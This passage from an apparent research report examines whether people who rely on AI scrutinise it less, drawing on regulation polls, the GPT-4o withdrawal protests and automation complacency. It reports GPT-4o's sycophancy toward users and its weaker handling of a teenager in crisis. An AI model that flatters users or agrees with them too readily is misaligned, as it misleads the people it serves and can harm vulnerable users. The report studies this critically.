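Support for regulation is high however pollsters word the question. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens in the spring, 48 per cent said AI should be much more regulated and another 27 per cent said somewhat more. In Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), 57 per cent of 2,840 voters wanted significant regulation and 9 per cent wanted minimal regulation. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) found that 60 per cent of registered voters wanted more regulation to limit AI's harm to society, including majorities of both AI users and non-users.

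### Too little, too much or about right

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most useful breakdown of views on regulation by AI use. It reports two surveys, one from the spring of 2026 and one from the summer, each of about 1,300 American adults from a randomly recruited panel. Heavy users said they had used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month, light users had used it less often, and non-users had not used it at all. The table shows the percentage of each group who thought the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

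| Group | Too little | About the right amount | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users, February to March | 60 | 34 | 5 |
| Light users, February to March | 70 | 21 | 8 |
| Non-users, February to March | 67 | 18 | 14 |
| Heavy users, June to July | 63 | 29 | 6 |
| Light users, June to July | 70 | 21 | 8 |
| Non-users, June to July | 71 | 15 | 13 |

"About the right amount" is the answer closest to system justification, because people who justify the status quo think it is roughly right. People who answer "too much" are also complaining about the status quo. Heavy users answer "too much" about half as often as non-users do, although they should give that answer more often than other people if they were mainly acting out of self-interest to protect a useful tool from interference.

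People may also say "about the right amount" because they have no strong view, or because they like the government in power. In the summer, when the president was a Republican, 31 per cent of Republicans gave this answer, compared with 12 per cent of Democrats. But party can't explain much of the gap between heavy and light users, because 34 per cent of Republicans and 33 per cent of Democrats were heavy users.

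The survey answer that the government has regulated AI "too much" is hard to interpret. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring figures, 12 per cent of people who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country gave that answer, compared with only 4 per cent of those who expected a very positive impact. Some of the pessimists may distrust anything the government does, and others may have misread the question.

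### How large is the gap?

The summer gap between heavy and light users who said "too little" was 7 points (63 against 70 per cent). To work out its margin of error, we first have to allow for weighting. Pollsters give some people's answers more weight so that the sample matches the population, which makes the results less precise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center puts the design effect, the factor by which this inflates the variance, at 1.67 for the summer survey. The 483 heavy users are therefore worth about 289 people in an unweighted sample (483 ÷ 1.67), and the 583 light users about 349. The standard error of the gap is

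√(0.63 × 0.37 / 289 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 349) ≈ 0.0375,

or 3.75 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of about 7.4 points either way. The true gap could therefore be anything from roughly zero to 14 points, and the summer result on its own falls just short of statistical significance. This calculation is approximate, because the design effect for the whole sample may not be exactly right for each group.

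In the spring the gap was significant, at 10 points with a margin of about 7. The gap in "about the right amount" answers was clearer in both surveys, at 13 points in the spring and 8 in the summer, each with a margin of just under 7. But the two surveys don't independently confirm each other, because 1,241 people took part in both.

There is probably a real difference, but it is modest. If heavy use caused all of it and every American became a heavy user, the share who say the government has done too little would fall from 68 per cent to about 63 per cent on the summer figures, or to 60 per cent on the spring ones. Most of the public would still support a politician who wanted to regulate AI.

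People who vote most reliably may also want more AI regulation than others. In a Verasight survey, 71 per cent of people who voted in a 2024 primary wanted significant regulation of AI, the highest share of any group.

### More hope, but much the same worries

Heavy users view AI more favourably than other people do, as system justification theory predicts. In the summer survey, 29 per cent of them expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 14 per cent of light users and 9 per cent of non-users. Heavy users were also more likely than light users to expect good effects on education, by 44 per cent to 23 per cent.

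However, heavy users see nearly as many drawbacks to AI as other people do. Some 69 per cent expected it to harm privacy and data security, the same as light users and one point more than non-users. Between 57 and 59 per cent of each group expected it to harm jobs. Heavy users were also as likely as light users to oppose new data centres in their area (60 per cent), and their opposition had risen by 12 points since the spring.

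This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy users will defend AI in general. It fits better with heavy users finding AI useful but having no particular reason to change their minds about its other effects. Their worries may be milder, though. Only 39 per cent of heavy users expected a *very* negative effect on privacy, compared with 46 per cent of light users and 51 per cent of non-users.

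A poll for the Washington AI Network, a forum for people from government, industry and academia, suggests a much sharper divide. Morning Consult asked 1,501 adults whose judgement on AI regulation they would trust more, an AI company's chief executive or their member of Congress (*New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide*, 2026). Among all adults, 34 per cent chose their member of Congress and 26 per cent the chief executive, but among the 18 per cent who use AI several times a day, 34 per cent chose their member of Congress and 44 per cent the chief executive.

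Heavy users and adults overall therefore trusted Congress equally often, but heavy users trusted chief executives more and were less often unsure (about 22 per cent, against 40 per cent of all adults). There were only around 270 heavy users, so the chief executives' 10-point lead over Congress in that group has a margin of error of about 10.5 points, even before allowing for weighting. It therefore isn't certain that heavy users prefer chief executives to Congress. They do seem to trust chief executives more than the public does, which would matter if it made them more willing to let companies regulate themselves.

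This poll warrants caution. The Washington AI Network released it on the day of a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft. Two-thirds of its heavy users supported a local data centre, compared with 17 per cent of heavy users in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's poll a few weeks later. The two polls defined heavy use differently, and Annenberg's let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

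Morning Consult also asked how often people check AI's answers against another source. Among heavy users, 34 per cent said they always do, compared with 15 per cent of all adults. This is weak evidence that heavy users are less complacent, because a third of all adults had never used a chatbot and so had nothing to check. Heavy users were also more likely to have acted on AI's advice in the past week without checking it (58 per cent, against about a quarter of all adults), but they use AI more often and so had more chances to skip a check.

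### People who like AI choose to use it

None of these comparisons shows that using AI changes anyone's views. People who already like AI are more likely to start using it (self-selection), and they would have been less keen on regulation anyway. Russell and colleagues found that the groups with the most favourable views of AI also used it most.

Some people avoid chatbots because they distrust them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that about half never used chatbots. Six in ten of these non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, and worries about privacy and accuracy came next. People who avoid chatbots because they consider them unsafe will probably want stricter rules for them too, so a survey would show non-users favouring regulation even if use had no effect on opinion.

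By a rough calculation, differences in what people expect from AI could explain about half of the 10-point gap between heavy and light users' views on regulation. In the spring, 43 per cent of people who expected a very positive impact from AI said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 83 per cent of those who expected a very negative one. If views on regulation depended only on these expectations, and not on how much people use AI, then about 62.7 per cent of heavy users and 67.4 per cent of light users would say "too little", given the mix of optimists and pessimists in each group. That is a gap of nearly 5 points.

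The other half may not come from use, since heavy and light users may differ in many other ways, such as income or occupation. The first half may not come from self-selection either, because using AI may have made heavy users more optimistic, which is one of the changes the theory predicts. To separate self-selection from the effects of use, researchers would need to know what people expected from AI before they started using it.

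Heavy users of AI tend to approve of it more than light users do, but this link is not strong enough to hold across age groups. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots (66 per cent) and the most negative about AI, with 48 per cent expecting it to harm society. Among people aged 65 and over, 23 per cent used chatbots and 35 per cent expected harm. Asian Americans, by contrast, used chatbots more than other ethnic groups did and were the most optimistic.

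*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used statistical controls to deal with such differences. It found that members of the public who used generative AI more often were more opposed to discouraging or banning AI systems that have experiences of their own, even after controlling for age, gender, religiosity and political views. But the study could not control for how much people had liked AI to begin with, and a ban on conscious machines is very different from the rules that legislatures usually debate.

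There is also some survey evidence on whether approval leads to less scrutiny. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults about whether they would support slowing down AI development and banning certain advanced systems. According to the Sentience Institute, people who trusted AI companies and AI technologies more were less inclined to support such restrictions, while those who trusted the government more were more inclined to. We would expect this pattern if approval weakens public scrutiny, but also if people who have looked at the evidence and think AI is safe see no need to restrict it.

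The finding about trust in government complicates Shepherd and Kay's argument that people who trust the government with a difficult subject avoid learning about it. People who trust the government may pay less attention to AI and still support more regulation of it. But many people who want AI regulated don't trust the government to do it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

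### Heavy use and real dependence

How often people use AI doesn't necessarily show how much they depend on it. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every evening could go back to a cookbook tomorrow, while a partially sighted man who uses AI twice a month to read his bank letters may depend on it a great deal.

Surveys of use could therefore miss a strong effect of dependence. Suppose a third of heavy users depend on AI and no light users do. If dependence made people 20 points less likely to say the government had done too little, the gap between heavy and light users would be about 7 points, as it was in the summer. Self-selection alone could also produce that gap.

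General questions about regulation may also hide differences between heavy and light users, because people can agree to more regulation without giving anything up. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports that support for international cooperation on AI fell from 47 to 34 per cent when it would require the United States to give up some control. A copywriter who depends on an AI tool might likewise favour stricter rules in general but object to one that took her tool away for three months of safety tests.

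People whose employers make them use AI would provide a better test. They chose their job but mostly didn't choose the tool, so self-selection should be weaker among them. They also can't stop using it without risking their job, which makes them more like the people in the experiments on costly exit. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 31 per cent of employed Americans say their job requires AI, while 44 per cent use it for work. If everyone whose job requires AI does use it, about seven in ten of those who use it at work are required to.

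Pollsters could check whether these workers are more or less satisfied with the rules on AI than people who use it just as often by choice. System justification theory predicts that they would be more satisfied, while less satisfaction would suggest reactance. Nobody seems to have published views on regulation split this way, although pollsters who already ask about regulation and whether people use AI by choice would need only one extra table.

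### Use rose and confidence did not

If using AI makes people approve of it, approval should rise as more people use it. Researchers at Rutgers surveyed 4,767 American adults in late 2024 and 5,154 in the summer of 2026. Between the surveys, the share who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50 to 72 per cent, but overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed, and was 46 per cent in 2026.

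This is evidence against a large effect of use, but not against a small one. If starting to use AI made a person 10 points more likely to have confidence in it, the 22-point rise in the share of users would raise confidence in the whole population by 2.2 points (0.22 × 10). With two samples of about 5,000 people, the margin of error on a change is about 2 points before allowing for weighting, so that increase could easily go unnoticed. An effect of 30 points per new user would have raised confidence by 6.6 points, which should have been detectable in the surveys.

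Even a large effect could have gone unnoticed if something else lowered confidence at the same time. Average confidence stayed flat, but it fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans. Politics probably drove these changes, since using AI is unlikely to have had opposite effects on the two parties. The share of Americans who said they were angry about AI also rose, from 19 to 30 per cent. Some new users might have been even angrier if they had never tried it.

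The trend is even weaker evidence about dependence. Rutgers counts anyone who has used a major AI tool as a user, and many of the new users may have tried a chatbot only a few times. People who already used AI in 2024 may have come to need it much more, but that would not change the share of people counted as users.

Other polls found that views of AI worsened as use spread. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans were using AI more and liking it less. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in March 2026, up 11 points in a year. The same seems to have happened in Great Britain, where the Office for National Statistics found that 38 per cent of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI in June 2026, up from 25 per cent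 in August 2024. Fewer people answered "don't know" than before, so some of the increase may come from people who were previously undecided.

Trends in support for regulation itself are harder to find. Rutgers's finding that 59 per cent of Americans wanted AI strictly regulated is for 2026 only. The University of Maryland has asked more than once about one rule, which would require AI programs that make decisions to pass a government test before anybody can use them. Support was 81 per cent in 2024 and has since been 79 per cent. Support for this rule has therefore barely changed over two years in which AI use grew rapidly.

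### Giving people access to AI

An experiment can avoid self-selection by randomly assigning who uses AI. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) did this in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age British adults who already had ChatGPT accounts. The researchers encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told the other 537 not to use it. Participants improved a rude and badly spelled email about a dispute at work, judged the persuasiveness of two texts about universal basic income, and answered questions about a difficult passage. The survey typically took 28 minutes.

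Of those who worked without ChatGPT, 67 per cent agreed that the government should limit the use of some forms of AI. Among those who could use it, the figure was 8.3 points lower, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 6 points either way. They were also 10 points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity, and more likely to think they would personally benefit from it. Haslberger and colleagues had predicted that using AI would instead make people more negative about it.

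This is the strongest evidence that using AI can itself reduce support for restrictions, but it is not evidence about dependence, because nobody comes to need a tool in half an hour. Participants had probably just seen ChatGPT do something useful, since the vast majority of those who used it rated it as useful. That good experience could explain the drop in support without any motive to defend AI. Haslberger and colleagues asked their questions straight after the tasks, so the effect may have faded within days.

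The ChatGPT group did not become more attached to the status quo in general either. Their support for government training programmes was 0.21 points higher than the others' on a five-point scale, and they placed themselves slightly further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that they wanted fewer limits on AI because they expected to benefit from it themselves, and more help for people it might hurt because they worried about those who would not benefit.

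*Does AI change what people expect from government?* (University of St.Gallen, 2025) cautions that its results reflect mid-2023, when ChatGPT was new and few workplaces relied on it. Only 30 per cent of participants used it at least weekly. People who now know AI well might learn little from three more tasks, and so would have less reason to change their minds.

Having AI make decisions about you may have a different effect from using it. In another experiment, some 1,500 American online workers learned that either an algorithm or a person had assigned their task. Those assigned a task by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, but several days later they were no more or less willing to let AI make decisions for the government. Reading experts' comments about the effects of AI did change their views.

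A longer trial suggests that people may become more open to AI only for the purposes they have used it for. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and the researchers assigned them personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. The share who would turn to AI to discuss a personal matter rose from 32 to 43 per cent in the personal group and from 25 to 34 per cent in the free-choice group, but hardly changed in the impersonal group (20 to 19 per cent). The groups already differed at the start, which makes the comparison less clear. If attitudes to regulation work the same way, a month of using AI for spreadsheets might make someone more relaxed about AI in accounting without changing her views on AI in hospitals.

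Another way to deal with self-selection is to follow the same people over time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,241 people twice, four months apart, and their use of AI changed quite a lot in between (the correlation between their two answers was 0.66). Researchers could use these data to check whether people who became heavier users also became more satisfied with the existing rules, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

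The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that the share of these people who said the government had done too little rose by 3.4 points, though this was not quite statistically significant. Over the same months, heavy use fell from 38 to 34 per cent in the full samples. That fall can't account for the change in opinion, because 4 points multiplied by a gap of 10 per cent is less than half a point.

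### What daily users think they know

Shepherd and Kay describe people who start out feeling ignorant, but daily users of AI feel well informed. Rutgers found that 82 per cent of them say they understand the basics of how AI works, compared with 59 per cent of all adults. But when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49 per cent right on average and the public as a whole got 48 per cent, about what they would have got by guessing.

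Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the report, concludes that using AI seems to raise confidence much faster than knowledge. Confident people may also take up AI sooner. The two measures also test slightly different things, since a person can understand the basics and still get half of a set of harder statements wrong. A paralegal who uses AI every day may know which kinds of citation it tends to invent but do badly on a quiz about how companies train it.

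If daily users do overestimate what they know about AI, they might scrutinise it less because they skip articles about its faults, thinking they already know them. In Shepherd and Kay's explanation, people instead avoid information that might upset their faith in others. So far, though, feeling informed does not seem to have reassured daily users much. In the Rutgers survey, 48 per cent of them said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults.

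## What happened when users lost an AI model they depended on?

The best-documented case of users losing a model they depended on is GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored after users protested, and withdrew again in February 2026. The protesters defended the model and attacked OpenAI, although they depended on both. They delayed the withdrawal by about six months but didn't prevent it.

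### Withdrawn, restored and withdrawn again

Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days after its release in May 2024. Many users liked its warm, informal manner, and some came to treat it as a friend or partner. Its training probably contributed. OpenAI trained updates to the model on millions of comparisons in which ChatGPT users had picked the reply they preferred, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in To Vima.

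GPT-4o was also sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In April 2025 an update made this so obvious that people on X and Reddit began baiting the model into absurd praise. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts that OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the release that the model "felt slightly off", but the company released the update because the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and went back to a March version, which was still sycophantic.

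On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest single complaint when OpenAI's staff took questions on Reddit. OpenAI partly reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?*, and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

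In late September, users noticed that ChatGPT sometimes answered emotional or sensitive messages with a different model even though they had selected GPT-4o. The head of ChatGPT confirmed this and called it a safety measure. A month later, questions about GPT-4o dominated a public Q&A with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He said the model had harmed some users but would stay available to paying adults, at least for now.

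On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said this was because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and newer models had better personalities and more settings for warmth. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that the company had also found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. Around the same time, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed somebody else.

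Users kept protesting after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a vigil on 28 February at which about thirty people brought hundreds of paper cranes to OpenAI's headquarters. By October, the main petition to keep GPT-4o had 23,930 signatures. Another petition, for OpenAI to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that other people could preserve and study it, had 472. OpenAI had not responded to the campaign.

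### What the protesters wrote

Three studies have analysed what people posted about the withdrawal. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts from just 381 accounts on X, posted with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and found signs of practical dependence in about 13 per cent, including one from someone who had used the model as a partner in a creative business. About 27 per cent showed emotional attachment, and 6 per cent showed both.

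Lai also used lists of words and phrases to test whether people who complained about losing a choice were more likely to appeal to users' rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 per cent also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 per cent of the others. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more or less likely to use the language of grief and friendship.

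The link between choice and rights depends heavily on 31 posts that used strongly coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which also mentioned rights. The 41 posts that described the loss of choice explicitly but less harshly mentioned rights no more often than posts in general (15 per cent). Lai treats the higher rate among the strongly worded posts as only suggestive. The two measures also overlap in meaning, because Lai counts talk of choice and consent as rights-based protest, and people who complain that they were forced to switch are likely to mention one or the other.

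In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, more than 90 per cent of them from X. Naito and a language model independently sorted each post into one of six categories. They classed 78 per cent of the Japanese posts and 38 per cent of the English ones as mainly expressing attachment. Only 6 of the 150 posts were mainly about how well the models performed.

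Naito attributes the gap between the languages to a stronger emphasis on relationships in Japanese culture, but didn't measure this. The coding rules may have widened the gap. Naito put ambiguous posts in whichever category had the stronger emotional tone, and posts with an ambiguous tone were more common in Japanese.

Wu's study, the largest of the three, covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, made by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu classified them using GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model the protesters wanted back. Accuracy checks are at an early stage and cover only the reasons people gave in 200 posts. About 40 per cent of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, and each post could be counted under two reasons.

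| Reason | Percentage of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37 |
| The model's style and the quality of its replies | 31 |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29 |
| No equivalent alternative | 28 |
| Public value and ethics | 25 |
| Personalised help and a history of working together | 11 |

As in the other two studies, attachment came up more often than practical dependence. But people who had both reasons may have mentioned only attachment, because a post about it may move readers more than one about disrupted work.

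Users also made a specific demand in nearly half of the posts. In 46 per cent of these, they wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility, and in 42 per cent they wanted to keep GPT-4o or get it back. In 21 per cent, they opposed changes to how the model behaved, including safety mechanisms and switching sensitive conversations to other models.

### The users who did not protest

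The Wall Street Journal estimated that the 0.1 per cent of users who still chose GPT-4o each day in January 2026 could have been hundreds of thousands of people. Wu's 6,270 accounts, which posted about ten times each, are a small and unusually committed minority of the people who used the model. The protesters argued that OpenAI's 0.1 per cent figure understated demand, because free users couldn't select GPT-4o and paying users had to switch back to it by hand.

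Selecting posts by hashtag also leaves out the comparison group needed to test system justification theory. A novelist could have planned her books with GPT-4o, depended on it as much as any protester did, and complained to her husband when it disappeared. But if she was happy with GPT-5 by October, she would have had no reason to post #keep4o. Without people like her in the sample, the posts can't show whether dependence made anybody more likely to defend the model.

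The posts also can't show whether users' opinions of GPT-4o improved after they lost it, because nobody asked the same users beforehand. People also write posts for an audience, and someone who wants a company to reverse a decision may describe the loss more strongly than she would in a confidential survey.

### The precedent of Replika

In 2023, the company behind Replika, an AI companion app, removed its erotic role-play features. Users still had the app and a companion with the same name, but it no longer behaved as they expected. Lai summarises a case study in which users treated the change as equivalent to their companion's death and felt betrayed by the company.

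Many users had a close relationship with their AI companion. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) summarises a Harvard Business School study in which about 37 per cent of Replika users called their companion a partner. Users also reported being more satisfied with it than with most of their human relationships, apart from those with close family.

Naito compares the protests over Replika and GPT-4o with the reactions to two other changes, the safety filters added to the image generator Stable Diffusion and the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. People grieved over Replika and GPT-4o, while the other two changes mainly led to complaints about creative limits, accuracy or cost. This fits the idea that attachment determines the kind of protest. But Naito chose the four cases as illustrations and judged the level of attachment in each. The changes also differed in how easily companies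 could reverse them.

Replika's company changed how the companion behaved but kept the product, which is closer to correcting a model than to retiring it. The case suggests that users can grieve when a company alters a model, not only when it removes one. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, similarly found that some members felt their companion's personality had drifted even when the model's version had not changed.

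### Loyal to the model, angry with the company

The protesters depended on OpenAI as well as on GPT-4o, since no other company could offer the model. If dependence makes people see a provider as more legitimate, the protesters should have been fairly lenient towards OpenAI. Instead, they accused it of cruelty, and one petition demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o". But any users who did become more lenient probably wouldn't have joined the protest, so this is evidence against the theory only for the people who protested.

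The timing fits reactance, the urge to win back a lost freedom. The protest began when OpenAI took the model away and surged again when it announced the final retirement. Laurin and colleagues found that people resist a restriction when it might not take effect, and OpenAI's quick reversal in August had shown users that its decisions could be undone.

By the same reasoning, people should have begun to rationalize the loss once it was final. Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement in February and then gradually declined. Some of those who stopped may have come to prefer the newer models, but others may have given up. The remaining campaigners asked for less and less, according to 量子位. They first demanded the model back, then asked OpenAI to release its weights, and by July 2026 a coalition was asking the company at least to promise not to delete it. That looks more like resignation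 than approval, because they still thought the decision was wrong.

Attachment explains the grief better than reactance. People can resent losing an option they never cared much about, but they are unlikely to call it a "digital friend", as one user called the model. Lai found that complaints about choice were associated with talk of rights but not with talk of friendship, which suggests that reactance and attachment both played a part and may have affected different people.

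Lai adds that many users couldn't see leaving as a solution, because they believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o. That left them only protest, which Hirschman called voice. Only about 2 per cent of the posts Wu classified were mainly about alternatives, though people who had moved to another service had less reason to keep posting. Some users cancelled their subscriptions in protest, and a member of the Reddit community who was grieving for her own companion mentioned that others had managed to transfer theirs to GPT-5.

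One ordinary reason users wanted GPT-4o back was that they liked it better. OpenAI accepted that some of them preferred its conversational style and needed more time to move their work to another model. System justification theory could also explain their reaction if GPT-4o was itself the status quo and people defended it because it was under threat.

### Did they excuse the model's faults?

If dependence made these users less critical, we would expect them to have played down GPT-4o's known faults, especially its sycophancy. There is little systematic evidence on whether they did. Wu's study has no category for posts about the model's own faults, so it can't show how often the protesters admitted, denied or ignored them.

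Some users dismissed the criticism. The Wall Street Journal reported that users compared the concern about GPT-4o and mental health to the old moral panic about violent video games. Brandon Estrella, who credits the model with talking him out of suicide, called its removal "evil". In Wu's study, about 13 per cent of the posts with a specific demand objected to the stigmatising of GPT-4o's users, for instance as addicted or delusional. Users who objected to this could still agree that the model flatters people too much.

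The campaign to release GPT-4o's weights is another small piece of evidence. The coalition behind it argued that OpenAI had rated the model as low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action. None of those ratings covers flattery or emotional harm, the faults people were worried about. The coalition may have been aware of these faults and chosen the arguments that best supported its case, as campaigners do.

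Ordinary users helped expose GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025 by posting examples of it. The model was still the default for everybody then, so heavy reliance on it did not stop people from mocking its faults in public. Nobody seems to have checked whether any of those critics later joined the protest against its removal.

Keeman and Keeman tested the protesters' claim that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. They ran 14 scripted conversations, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness, with GPT-4o and two newer models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Each conversation was run five times with each model. An automated system scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. Average empathy scores were almost the same for all three models, between 8.73 and 8.83.

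The newer models were better at recognising a crisis: GPT-5-mini averaged 9.20 and GPT-4o 8.41. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But GPT-4o was more careful about giving advice that people should get from a professional (9.70 against 9.28).

These results don't show that the protesters were wrong. The scoring system belongs to Michael Keeman's company, and nobody has yet validated it against human experts. It may also fail to measure the humour and ease of conversation that users valued. In addition, GPT-5-mini was not the main replacement for GPT-4o that OpenAI offered paying subscribers.

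The study suggests that loyal users might underrate a model's faults even if they have no wish to defend it. Keeman and Keeman point out that a person in crisis is badly placed to judge whether the model has noticed the crisis. A user can remember fifty comforting conversations and never learn that the model missed a warning sign in one of them. More experience with a model therefore doesn't always give people a more accurate view of it.

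### Does attachment make a model harder to correct?

Naito argues that attachment can "rapidly narrow the governance window", the period in which companies or regulators can change a model before backlash makes the change too difficult. The idea is plausible, but two days of posts can only show that people were upset. Naito didn't measure whether anyone delayed or abandoned a correction as a result.

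The history of GPT-4o partly supports the claim. After the protest in August, OpenAI kept the model in ChatGPT for another 190 days, although its chief executive later said the model was harming some users. Attachment may not have been the only reason OpenAI kept it. People involved in training GPT-4o said it had helped ChatGPT gain many daily users, and a company has commercial reasons to keep a popular product even if nobody protests.

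The protest also did not stop OpenAI from limiting GPT-4o before retiring it. The company restricted the model to paying subscribers, who had to select it for each new chat, and moved some sensitive conversations to other models. It then retired GPT-4o even though more than 20,000 people had signed petitions against this. OpenAI also faced pressure from people suing it, whose lawyers say the lawsuits pushed it to act. In this case, users' attachment made correction slower and harder but did not prevent it.

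The harm caused by the delay is hard to estimate. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, has collected 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots and says that most involve GPT-4o. GPT-4o would probably account for most cases even if it were no worse than other models, because it was the default in the most popular chatbot for over a year. To measure the harm from the delay, researchers would need to know how many cases began after August 2025 and whether those users would have been safer with GPT-5.

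OpenAI removed GPT-4o without notice in August 2025 but has since given users more time to adjust. It gave about two weeks' notice when it removed the model again in 2026. In May 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4.5 with 30 days' notice and o3 with 90, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Naito recommends such overlaps between old and new models because they soften the backlash. Overlaps work well when a model is merely out of date, but 90 days is a long time to keep a dangerous model running.

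Users can also influence later models. OpenAI says that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality. This could be harmless, since a model can be friendly without agreeing with everything. But if people partly missed the flattery, a company that tries to please them could bring that fault back in a new model.

The sycophantic update of April 2025 shows more directly how users' approval can weaken oversight. OpenAI released the update despite its testers' doubts because users liked it. Those users had only tried the update, so they can hardly have come to depend on it. People's initial liking for a model may therefore weaken a check on its release before anyone has become attached to it.

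The protesters wanted more oversight in some respects and less in others. They most often demanded that OpenAI account for its decisions, and a petition against switching sensitive conversations to other models asked the company to stop passing those models off as GPT-4o. Such disclosure would help outsiders detect faults. But many protesters also opposed the safety measures that OpenAI used to correct the model, and some wanted it to publish the weights, which would let anyone run a copy of GPT-4o that OpenAI could not fix or withdraw. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic promised in November 2025 to store the weights of every model it has released for as long as the company exists, which preserves the models without giving up the ability to correct them.

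## Do operators check AI less as they come to rely on it?

People who supervise AI systems check some things less closely as they get used to the systems. Most of the evidence points to inattention, lack of time or a reasonable change in how they supervise. None of it separates the effect of wanting to think well of the system from these other causes.

### Attention, skill and motive

Suppose a hospital pharmacist checks the doses an AI system recommends. After eight months without an error, she glances at each dose and accepts it while thinking about the next patient. This is automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works. She may have an accurate opinion of the system and still miss its next mistake.

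She could also lose the ability to check. If she stops working out children's doses herself, she may read a wrong dose carefully and still not notice the mistake. Or she could notice it and excuse it because the pharmacy can no longer keep up with its prescriptions without the system. The patient gets the wrong dose in every case, but system justification theory predicts only the last failure, which is motivated defence.

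*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces concern about such failures to Lisanne Bainbridge. She argued in 1983 that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the experience they need to step in when something goes wrong. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey connected complacency with automation bias, which means following an automated system's output despite other evidence that it is wrong. A pharmacist shows automation bias if she accepts the system's dose for a child even though the weight on the child's chart contradicts it.

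Parasuraman and Manzey explained automation complacency and automation bias mainly as problems of attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for people's attention, and it affects experts as well as beginners. On this account, people can stop watching a system even if they neither like it nor need it.

### When less checking makes sense

Checking takes time, so people should check less if a system improves. A check is worth making if

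p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that an output is faulty, d is the chance that the check catches the fault, L is the cost of a fault that gets through, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a programmer needs 3 minutes to review a piece of AI-written code, 1 piece in 50 is faulty, she catches half the faults, and each one she misses costs 10 hours of repairs. A check then saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 600 = 6 minutes on average, which is worth 3 minutes of her time.

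If only 1 piece in 200 is faulty, checking saves an average of 1.5 minutes and she is right to skip it. But if the code controls a medical pump and a missed fault would take 100 hours to deal with, the average saving rises to 15 minutes and she should go back to checking.

A sensible person checks an AI system more when it makes more errors or when its errors could do more harm. A complacent person checks less after a run of good results, even when a fault would be serious. Someone defending a system they depend on would check it less or report fewer of its faults as it became harder to give up, even if its error rate and the possible harm stayed the same.

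### More automatic approval and more interruptions

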